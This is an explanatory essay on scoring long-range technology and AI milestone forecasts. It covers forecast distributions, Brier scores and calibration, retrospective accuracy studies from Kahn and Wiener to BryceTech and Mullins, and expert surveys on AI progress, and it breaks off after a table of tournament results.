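# How far expert forecasts of technology milestones should guide preparation when experts disagree

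## What does a milestone forecast claim, and how is it scored?

Technology forecasting is predicting what technologies will be able to do, and when. Much of it concerns milestones, which are specified technological or scientific achievements whose arrival people can date at least roughly, such as the first fusion power station to supply a national grid or the first computer able to break the encryption on bank transfers. Governments, companies and charitable funders ask experts for such forecasts because preparing for a technology takes time and money, which they usually have to commit before anyone knows when it will come.

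Experts often disagree by decades. Early in 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI systems comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his middle estimate for the full automation of remote work. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, contrasts the two forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay about planning when nobody knows the date.

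Part of that gap comes from wording, since Amodei and Erdil named different achievements. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), lists using the same words for very different things among 14 common mistakes. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2019 essay for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), cites a 1964 forecast with the same problem. It predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that milestone was reached depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions.

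### A spread of dates

Even when everyone agrees on a milestone's wording, the forecaster does not know when it will arrive. A full forecast is therefore a forecast distribution, which gives the forecaster's probability for each possible arrival date, including "never". The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. People who want one number usually quote either the median or the most likely year, which can be different.

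Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his distribution for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". As Ord explains, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then because most of the probability lies in a long tail of later dates. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. If this forecast were shortened to "four years", Ord thinks almost everyone would take it to mean between three and five.

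Weather forecasters debated decades ago whether forecasts could ignore uncertainty. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's 1993 judgment that ignoring it "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Two invented experts, Narrow and Wide, who forecast the same milestone, can illustrate this loss for a planner.

| Chance of arrival | Narrow | Wide |
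|---|---|---|
| within 5 years | 2% | 20% |
| within 10 years | 15% | 38% |
| within 15 years | 50% | 50% |
| within 25 years | 93% | 65% |
| later than 25 years, or never | 7% | 35% |

Both experts give a median date 15 years away, so a survey that asked only for medians would show them agreeing. But Narrow thinks the milestone has a 2% chance of arriving within five years, and Wide thinks the chance is 20%. For anyone whose preparations take five years, these are two very different forecasts. Wide also gives a wait of more than 25 years five times the probability that Narrow does.

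### What a study can score

Studies of forecasting accuracy measure different things, and forecasts can score well on one measure and badly on another.

The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether it came true. In 1980 a forecaster wrote that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. It was about 6.1 billion, so a strict grader would mark the forecast false. A grader who measured the size of the error would rate the same forecast well, since it was off by less than 5%. For milestones, the error is measured in years. If a forecaster said 1990 and the milestone arrived in 1997, the error is seven years. Graders cannot always switch freely between the two methods. A follow-up study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year, including forecasts that were not really about timing, and he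 reports that this led to odd verdicts in many cases.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about one in five will happen. Checking calibration requires numerical probabilities, but forecasters gave none in most of the long-range exercises Muehlhauser looked at. They wrote "possibly" or "likely", or did not indicate their confidence.

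A high share of true predictions shows very little about a forecaster's calibration unless we know the probabilities she gave. Suppose an expert makes 100 predictions and 80 come true. If she gave each an 80% chance, her calibration is perfect. If she gave each a 99% chance, she expected one failure and got twenty, and anyone who relied on her near-certainty would have been badly let down. The share of true predictions also depends on how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser's example of an easy prediction is that the world will hold more than 5 billion people in ten years. A forecaster can fill a list with such predictions and get nearly all of them right.

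### A Brier score by hand

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the usual way to score stated probabilities in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are four invented forecasts of the chance that some milestone arrives by 2030, with their outcomes.

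| Milestone | Stated chance | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | arrived (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| B | 70% | arrived (1) | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| C | 60% | did not arrive (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| D | 20% | did not arrive (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecaster did better than that. Now let her drop the shades of doubt and announce 100% for A, B and C and 0% for D. She is still on the right side three times out of four. But milestone C now costs her a full 1, her average rises to 0.25, and she has done no better than the person who said 50% to everything. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared gap for the event *not* happening, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the ones here.)

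A forecaster gets the best score she can expect, which is the lowest, by announcing the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance is p and announces q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't control p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself". The Weather Bureau's figures gave him reason to worry about overconfidence. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only half the time when the stated chance of rain was 80% or more.

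Good calibration alone is of little use. Muehlhauser points out that anyone can appear very well calibrated by forecasting, at 50% confidence, that a fair coin will come up heads. Suppose that 30 of 100 milestones arrive by a certain deadline. One forecaster gives every milestone a 30% chance. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which technologies to prepare for. A second forecaster gives 90% to 20 of the milestones, of which 18 arrive, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 arrive. She is also perfectly calibrated, and she has identified most of the milestones that arrived by the deadline. Her Brier score is 0.12, better than his 0.21.

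*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, defines *sharpness* as how concentrated a forecast distribution is, and repeats the standard advice to be as sharp as calibration allows. Narrow is sharper than Wide, but whether Narrow is also the better forecaster depends on whether events Narrow gives a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty.

A Brier score means little until it is compared with what a forecaster could have scored on the same questions with little effort. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,499 questions about events a few months ahead, mostly in politics, business and law. About 29% of them resolved "yes", so a forecaster who knew this share and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.21. The AI model Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134,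 which is a real improvement on 0.21, but a smaller one than on the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time.

### Missed dates, and dates still to come

When a named year passes without the milestone, people often learn almost nothing about the forecaster's skill, though they tend to dismiss the forecaster. Narrow and Wide each gave a 50% chance that the milestone would not arrive within 15 years, so its absence by then would not help to choose between them. Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance that 2028 would end without AI of the kind he describes. A single event can be informative when forecasts differ sharply about it. Wide gave arrival within five years ten times the probability that Narrow did, so arrival by then would count heavily against Narrow.

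Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields a single draw from a distribution, so telling a sound 70% forecast from a poor 60% one usually takes outcomes on many questions. As a rough calculation, if the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the questions are independent, it takes about 340 of them before the expected lead is twice its standard error. Technology milestones are often correlated, since one advance can bring several of them at once, and in that case even 340 questions would be too few.

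Most long-range forecasts also can't be scored yet because they have not come due. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts asked about events up to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser notes that when Tetlock published it in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so the study's "long-term" accuracy is mostly accuracy at three to five years.

Scoring early also skews the result. Suppose an expert predicts that each of five milestones will arrive in ten years, and they arrive after 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years. Her errors cancel out over the whole set. But a researcher who checks in year eight finds two arrivals, six and three years ahead of her date, and concludes that she is too cautious by an average of four and a half years. Grading only forecasts whose named date has passed tends to produce the opposite error, because it includes an expert's earliest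 dates and leaves out milestones that she placed far in the future but that came early.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that tests of AI systems can give away the answer when they grade a question before its deadline. They give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks you to predict whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and wants to grade your answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet be sure of a no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one test set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been checked.

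Scoring milestone forecasts means picking a past date, reading off the probability each forecaster gave to arrival by then, and scoring every milestone on the list, whether or not it has arrived. Levermore (2023) calculated a Brier score this way for a 2016 expert survey on AI. Five years after Narrow and Wide made their forecasts, this method can test only the 2% and the 20%, not their probabilities for later dates. But those two numbers matter most to a planner with a short time to prepare.

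### What a planner needs to know about timing

How much of a forecast distribution matters depends on what one would do with it. A preparation takes money and effort that could have gone to other work. It also has a lead time, which is the time from the decision to prepare until the preparation works, and a lifespan, which is how long it keeps working without renewal. Stockpiled medicines expire and trained staff find other jobs, while a well-built sea wall may stand for a century.

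A preparation started now that takes 5 years to get ready and then lasts for 10 will be working if the milestone arrives between 5 and 15 years from now. Narrow puts the chance of that at 48% and Wide at 30%. The early-arrival probability, which is the chance that the milestone arrives before a preparation started now would be ready, is 2% for Narrow and 20% for Wide. Both give a 50% chance that the milestone arrives after 15 years or never, in which case the preparation will lapse first and someone must pay to renew it. If the lead time were 15 years instead, the early-arrival probability would be 50% on both forecasts.

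Ord reasons in the same way about whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, counting planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to take it up. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within those five years at about one in five. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He treats a book that comes too late as worthless, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. This calculation doesn't use his median date for transformative AI, which is 2038.

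Before committing, a planner needs to know how likely the milestone is to arrive within the lead time, and how likely it is to arrive while the preparation still works. How high those probabilities must be to justify the cost is a separate calculation. An expert's median date alone gives neither probability, except that the first is 50% if the lead time ends on that date.

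## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

To decide how far to trust an expert's probability that a technology will arrive early, a planner would want to know how often events that experts gave the same probability have happened. Few long-range technology forecasters stated probabilities, so hardly any such record exists. Researchers have instead taken old lists of dated predictions, most of them from the 1960s to the 1990s, and counted how many came true. The share they found ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in their grading rules.

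### Famous failures

Arguments about technology forecasting often begin with physicists who were wrong about nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction almost immediately afterwards. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", but within four years he was overseeing the first nuclear reactor. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years, but they flew in 1903. Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both use these stories to argue that nobody should rely heavily on an eminent scientist's confident denial.

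Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in Technology Forecasting?*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks the stories are weaker evidence for it than they seem. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent. Fermi may therefore have been a well-calibrated forecaster, and this may have been the one time in ten that such a possibility comes true. Only his other forecasts could show whether he was well calibrated. The Wright story comes from a speech Wright gave in 1908. He may have exaggerated it, or he may only have been venting his frustration when he made the forecast in 1901.

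Some of Aird's readers disagreed. One commenter pointed out that a sound forecast helps a listener no more than a bad one if its wording misleads him. The commenter added that Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible four years before his reactor ran, so even he lacked most of the information he needed. Aird replied that misleading wording and poor judgment call for different remedies. Asking for a number fixes the wording, but if the expert's judgment is poor, a number may only make the error look precise.

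More stories of this kind would not resolve the disagreement, because people found the existing ones by looking for experts' mistakes. Aird reckons such a search would have been almost as likely to turn up four good examples if experts were right 99% of the time as if they were right 1% of the time. Commenting on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if nuclear weapons and aircraft are both among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2% of important technologies took nearly everyone by surprise. That is only a minimum, because the other 98 may include more surprises.

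People pick out successes in the same way. In 2014, newspapers celebrated the forecasts for that year that Isaac Asimov had made in 1964. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of nobody who had counted how many of them were right and how many were wrong.

### A search for better evidence

Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He reports in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he found a few but could learn little from any of them. The studies shared faults that make any accuracy score hard to interpret, such as vague wording, missing probabilities and questions of unknown difficulty. They also had practical problems. For example, researchers who tried to check a 1967 forecast that there would be about 232 million Americans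 aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises later checked the forecasts. Very few of the studies could show why one set of forecasts did better than another, since nobody had assigned forecasters to methods at random. Almost nobody had recorded a baseline when the forecasts were made, such as what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted.

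These faults can bias results in either direction. Grading an ambiguous forecast generously raises the forecaster's score, while requiring the right year lowers it. A reader who knows the grading rule can often tell whether a result is too high or too low.

### The 1967 list

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities independently grade the predictions on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant the judge could not understand the prediction.

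*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. This rule was strict, since an item failed with an average of 2.125 if seven judges rated it 2 and the eighth rated it 3. The judges also differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had happened. They agreed most on plain statements such as "direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers", and least on items like new techniques for keeping fit.

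Albright sorted the 100 items into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and below about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The fields average about 11 items each, so one more or one fewer correct item typically changes a field's score by nine percentage points. The scores are therefore too coarse to rank the weaker fields, though the lead of computers and communication is large.

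Muehlhauser accepted Albright's grades and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their 100 forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds, from 1:5 to 5:1, correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought the 25 were less likely than the 100, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83%. They should then have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true, but about 45 did.

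On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident. If they had given every item a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50%. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" meant something between 65% and 90% and the deadline was looser, and still finds them overconfident, though less grossly. Kahn and Wiener did write that their book was not "an attempt to 'predict' any particular aspect of the future", but Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to cover the book's broad scenarios and not the list.

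### Military technology for 2020

Forecasts of weapons and military equipment have the highest accuracy score in this literature. Kott and Perconti searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 in technical detail, and settled on five: a novel by a US Army intelligence officer, a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and the findings of an Army planning project, some of which referred to 2025. They drew out 81 statements, nearly all about land warfare, such as "a tank munition will be laser-guided".

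Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, graded the statements within their own fields. They scored each statement from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit allowed. They gave a technology full marks if, by 2020, any technologically advanced country had tested and demonstrated a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

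Several grading choices helped the forecasters. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to assess. They reasonably did not require that armies had adopted a technology, because adoption depends on politics and wars as well as engineering. They also gave full credit for technologies that arrived early, so a system that appeared in 2001 counted towards a forecast for 2020. Other choices hurt the forecasters. When a source said that something might become available if research went well, the study treated this as a claim that it would. The study also graded the forecasts about two years before the target date, so it may have missed a few technologies that arrived later but still on time.

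Some of the 81 statements contradict each other because the five sources disagreed. Among the nine statements about weapons for targets in direct view, one predicts that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms, and another predicts a combat aircraft with a laser that can destroy other aircraft. Two others disagree in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most seven of the nine could have come fully true, however skilled the forecasters were. This group's average score of 0.50, the lowest of any group, therefore partly reflects disagreement among the sources.

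Kott and Perconti offer two more generous counts. The success rate is 81% if every statement graded at least half true counts as a success, and 89% if a forecast only needs to have pointed to a line of research that has since advanced and still attracts funding. The 89% figure may interest someone choosing research topics, but it doesn't help a planner with dates. Kott and Perconti conclude that such forecasts are accurate enough to support decisions about research. Both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which Perconti directed, so graders from outside the Army would have been a useful check on that conclusion.

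The study counts failed forecasts, but not technologies that arrived though no one on the list had forecast them. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the more profound limitation, and they think missing a technology is as serious an error as a false alarm. It may be a worse error for a country that a rival surprises with a new weapon.

They compare their result with Parente and Anderson-Parente's (2011) smaller study of 18 scenarios written in 1981 about mental health care. The forecasters predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13, or 72%. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

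### Grading the date

BryceTech, an American analytics company, has tested more forecasts than anyone else in this field and used a much stricter rule. A forecast succeeds only if the event happens close enough to the named year, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between forecast and target. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense with about 300 technology forecasts. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analyses those forecasts. A 2012 extension drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to the trade publication New Space Economy.

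Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of long-range forecasts alone, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). It used 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 by bodies such as the United Nations, NASA and the research institute RAND. Muehlhauser chose the documents because effort had evidently gone into them. Their forecasts were all for at least ten years ahead and covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435 of them, of which 152 (35%) succeeded.

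The dating rule fits some forecasts badly. In 1975 a forecaster said that NASA's deep-space network would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. It did, but the antennas had been in place since 1972, so the study recorded a failure with an error of 13 years. Another forecast, from 1978, put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would consider close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure because the share had passed 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. Open Philanthropy lists these cases among the reasons for drawing no major conclusions from the study.

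Mullins reports that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, which she calculates would succeed 21% of the time. Her figures support this for forecasts that extended numerical trends, which succeeded 49% of the time, but not for expert forecasts, which succeeded 17% of the time. She tested whether a method did so much worse than 21% that chance was an unlikely explanation. With only 58 expert forecasts in the test, their shortfall was too small to rule out chance, but that doesn't show that experts did better than guessing. The 21% is itself open to question because it depends on assumptions about how far ahead a guesser would look and when events could occur.

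The study also finds that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this calculation leaves out every event that had not happened. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, only 236 had an arrival date to compare with the predicted one. A forecast of commercial fusion power for 1995, for example, would not have counted, even though its error is large and still growing. The analysis also removed twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years. The even balance therefore holds only for events that arrived within about two decades of the predicted date, and a planner can learn little from it about how often experts predict things that do not happen.

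### Asking the experts twice

In a Delphi survey, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers and then answers again. The second round is meant to let people correct mistakes without deferring to the most vocal members. *Evaluating Delphi Survey Accuracy in Transportation* (Niyazov, Maibakh and colleagues, 2026) checked the transport forecasts from Japan's technology foresight surveys and found that 26.4% of the first-round forecasts were accurate, compared with 23.4% of the second-round ones.

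The fall of three percentage points is small, but the second round costs time and money and is meant to improve on the first. Here the experts did slightly worse after seeing one another's answers. Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima (2025), in *Biases in Expert Judgements in Large-Scale S&T Delphi Surveys*, re-examined earlier surveys before starting a new one, mainly because they were concerned about the bias that can arise as answers converge in the second round. Answers can converge whether or not the group is moving towards the truth, so a planner who reads the narrower spread as greater certainty may prepare for too small a range of dates.

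In comments published by HSE University, Alexey Sukharev, one of the transport study's authors, suggests that medium-range forecasts are often wrong because experts may struggle to tell which of several similar technologies will succeed commercially. They found it hard, for instance, to foresee that battery-powered cars would win out over hydrogen fuel cell cars, so an expert could correctly expect clean cars but predict a date for the wrong type.

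### Energy use and energy costs

Energy forecasts in Mullins's collection did slightly worse than average, with 10 successes out of 32. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use and found that those from the 1970s were mostly far too high. Actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecast range. According to New Space Economy's summary, one of their explanations was that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated surprises that their models left out, including the efficiency gains that followed the 1970s oil embargoes. High prices led people to change their behaviour, which the models had treated as fixed.

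Cost forecasts have allowed a more direct comparison between experts and trends. In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared ranges that experts had given for the future costs of six energy technologies with ranges from simple models. These models assume that costs fall at a steady rate over time, or by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. Meng and colleagues ran the models using only data available at various past dates, then checked both sets of ranges against costs in 2019.

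The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' middle estimates were closer. This is stronger evidence than most comparisons of method, because both sets of forecasts covered the same technologies and included uncertainty ranges. But the model forecasts were made in hindsight, and a researcher who already knows that costs fell steadily may be inclined to choose a model with steady falls. Both approaches also underestimated progress in almost every technology, so someone who had followed the better method would still have prepared for cheap clean energy too late.

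In *A Strategy to Improve Expert Technology Forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) suggest a remedy for experts' narrow ranges. They think specialists in a technology pay too little attention to the policies, markets and public attitudes that also determine its future. They propose bringing in a second group who know about these factors and passing the forecasts back and forth between the groups. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on such factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help.

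Wider ranges would have helped Kahn and Wiener, as well as the energy forecasters of the 1970s. But wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the outcome about as often as the forecasters claim, which takes years to find out.

### How horizon, method and type of technology matter

The overall scores from these studies are not measurements of the same thing.

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Counted as right | Share right |
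|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 years | average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | about 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 health-care scenarios | 30 years | happened or did not happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | about 20–30 years | a working system anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Fye and colleagues | technology forecasts | 11 years or more | within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 14% |
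| Mullins | 435 forecasts in six domains | 10 years or more | within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 35% |

Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a new kind of drone for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. The forecast is entirely true under Kott and Perconti's rule but fails under BryceTech's, because the drone appeared before the window opened in 2012. A military planner who relied on the forecast would have been right to expect the drone but 15 years late in preparing for it. BryceTech's rule is therefore more relevant to lead times, and forecasters do much worse under it.

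Accuracy seems to fall as the horizon lengthens, at least over the first decade or so. In the figures that Kott and Perconti quote from Fye and colleagues, 38 to 39% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons up to ten years, and 14% at longer ones. Mullins found no further decline among long-range forecasts, of which 34% succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. The scoring rule may hide a decline, because it allows larger errors at longer horizons. A forecast for ten years ahead can be wrong by three years and still count as a success, while one for 30 years ahead can be wrong by nine. If forecasters' errors in years grew in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would stay level while the forecasts became less useful for deciding when a preparation must be ready.

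Philip Tetlock's study of political experts found a gentler decline in accuracy over shorter periods. According to Open Philanthropy's review, experts' stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for events one or two years away, and 16 points for events mostly three to five years away. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from roughly 16% to 13%. In a later tournament Tetlock helped run, ordinary forecasters were near chance about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on earlier short-range questions, were still well above chance a year out, and about as accurate as they were four months out. None of these results cover forecasts ten years ahead, and the questions were mostly about politics.

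In these studies, extending measured trends worked better than asking for opinions. In Mullins's collection, forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion. When the event did happen, the trend forecasts were off by about five years on average and the expert forecasts by about ten. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, which was hard to grade. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The comparison may therefore reflect that report as much as experts in general. Selection is another problem, because people can extend a trend only where someone has been collecting data, and steady, well-measured quantities are probably easier to forecast by any method.

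The energy cost comparison avoids that problem and supports the same conclusion. New Space Economy reports that in earlier BryceTech work, experts were the best source on whether an event would happen, but numerical methods were better at predicting when. This suggests that planners could ask experts which milestones are plausible, then look for a measured trend before accepting their dates. Letting experts adjust the trend may not help. Mullins cites a 1983 study in which expert revisions made quantitative forecasts less accurate.

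Albright found that the 1967 list's forecasts about information technology were more accurate than its others, and the military forecasts show a similar pattern. Kott and Perconti compared 38 statements about sensors, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare with 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. The first group averaged 0.87 and the second 0.65. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance is about 0.4% if half-true forecasts count as successes and 3.5% if they count as failures.

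BryceTech's first project also found that forecasts were more accurate for computers and autonomous systems than for other technologies. But when Fye and colleagues tested nine possible influences on accuracy, only forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect, so the evidence that the type of technology matters is weaker than the two comparisons suggest. Albright's explanation for the difference is that computing and communication already had steady trends in cost and capability in 1967, which forecasters could extend. If he is right, the advantage comes from having such a trend to extend, and predicting when an information technology without one will arrive may be no easier than predicting when a new weapon will.

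## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Some of those dates had already passed without human-level AI. As in most older studies of technology forecasts, few of the forecasters had given probabilities, so nobody could check their calibration.

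Later researchers asked experts for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll in which the experts' median estimate gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It is too early to score these forecasts. Nearly all the AI forecasts that can be scored looked only a few years ahead and covered narrower outcomes, such as test scores, company revenues and particular skills. Forecasters have predicted some of these much more accurately than others.

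### The 2016 survey of researchers

In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a person or writing good Python code. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore judged that AI systems had publicly achieved ten of the tasks. To allow for the year of trying, he compared this count with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be feasible by then. Several of his judgments were close, and his 90% interval for the true count was seven to 15.

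The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. The margin is modest, partly because of a shortcut in the scoring. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had given, and counted anything below 10% as 10%, rather than estimating a full forecast distribution for each task. That puts 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. Six of the 24 were achieved, as were three of the seven and the one at 90%. Those six account for about 70% of the total penalty. For one of them, Python code, the researchers had given a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, so their real probability at 5.5 years was well above the 10% they were scored on.

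Ten tasks out of 32 is 31%, and someone who had known that share in advance and answered 31% for every task would also have scored 0.21. The researchers did not know the share, so they deserve credit for matching this score, but mostly for judging the overall pace. Levermore tested whether they also knew which tasks would come first by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random. The score worsened to 0.31, but he did this only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

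Levermore also recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every task to take more, or less, time than they said. Two versions of his analysis are online, and the scores in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) are slightly lower than those in the other.

| Waiting times | Brier score, first version | Brier score, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.27 |
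| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| as forecast | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.26 |

In both versions the researchers' own dates did best. A planner who had moved every date later to correct for hype would have done worse than one who took the dates as given. The test is crude because the rounding moves a task from 10% to 50% once its median date falls inside the cutoff. Five of the 32 tasks had medians of 5 or 5.5 years, so a small shift changes several scores at once.

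### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI forecasters look much worse in the next large set of scored forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve.

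Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
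|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Four surprises in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck, even though the same improvement in language models caused all of them.

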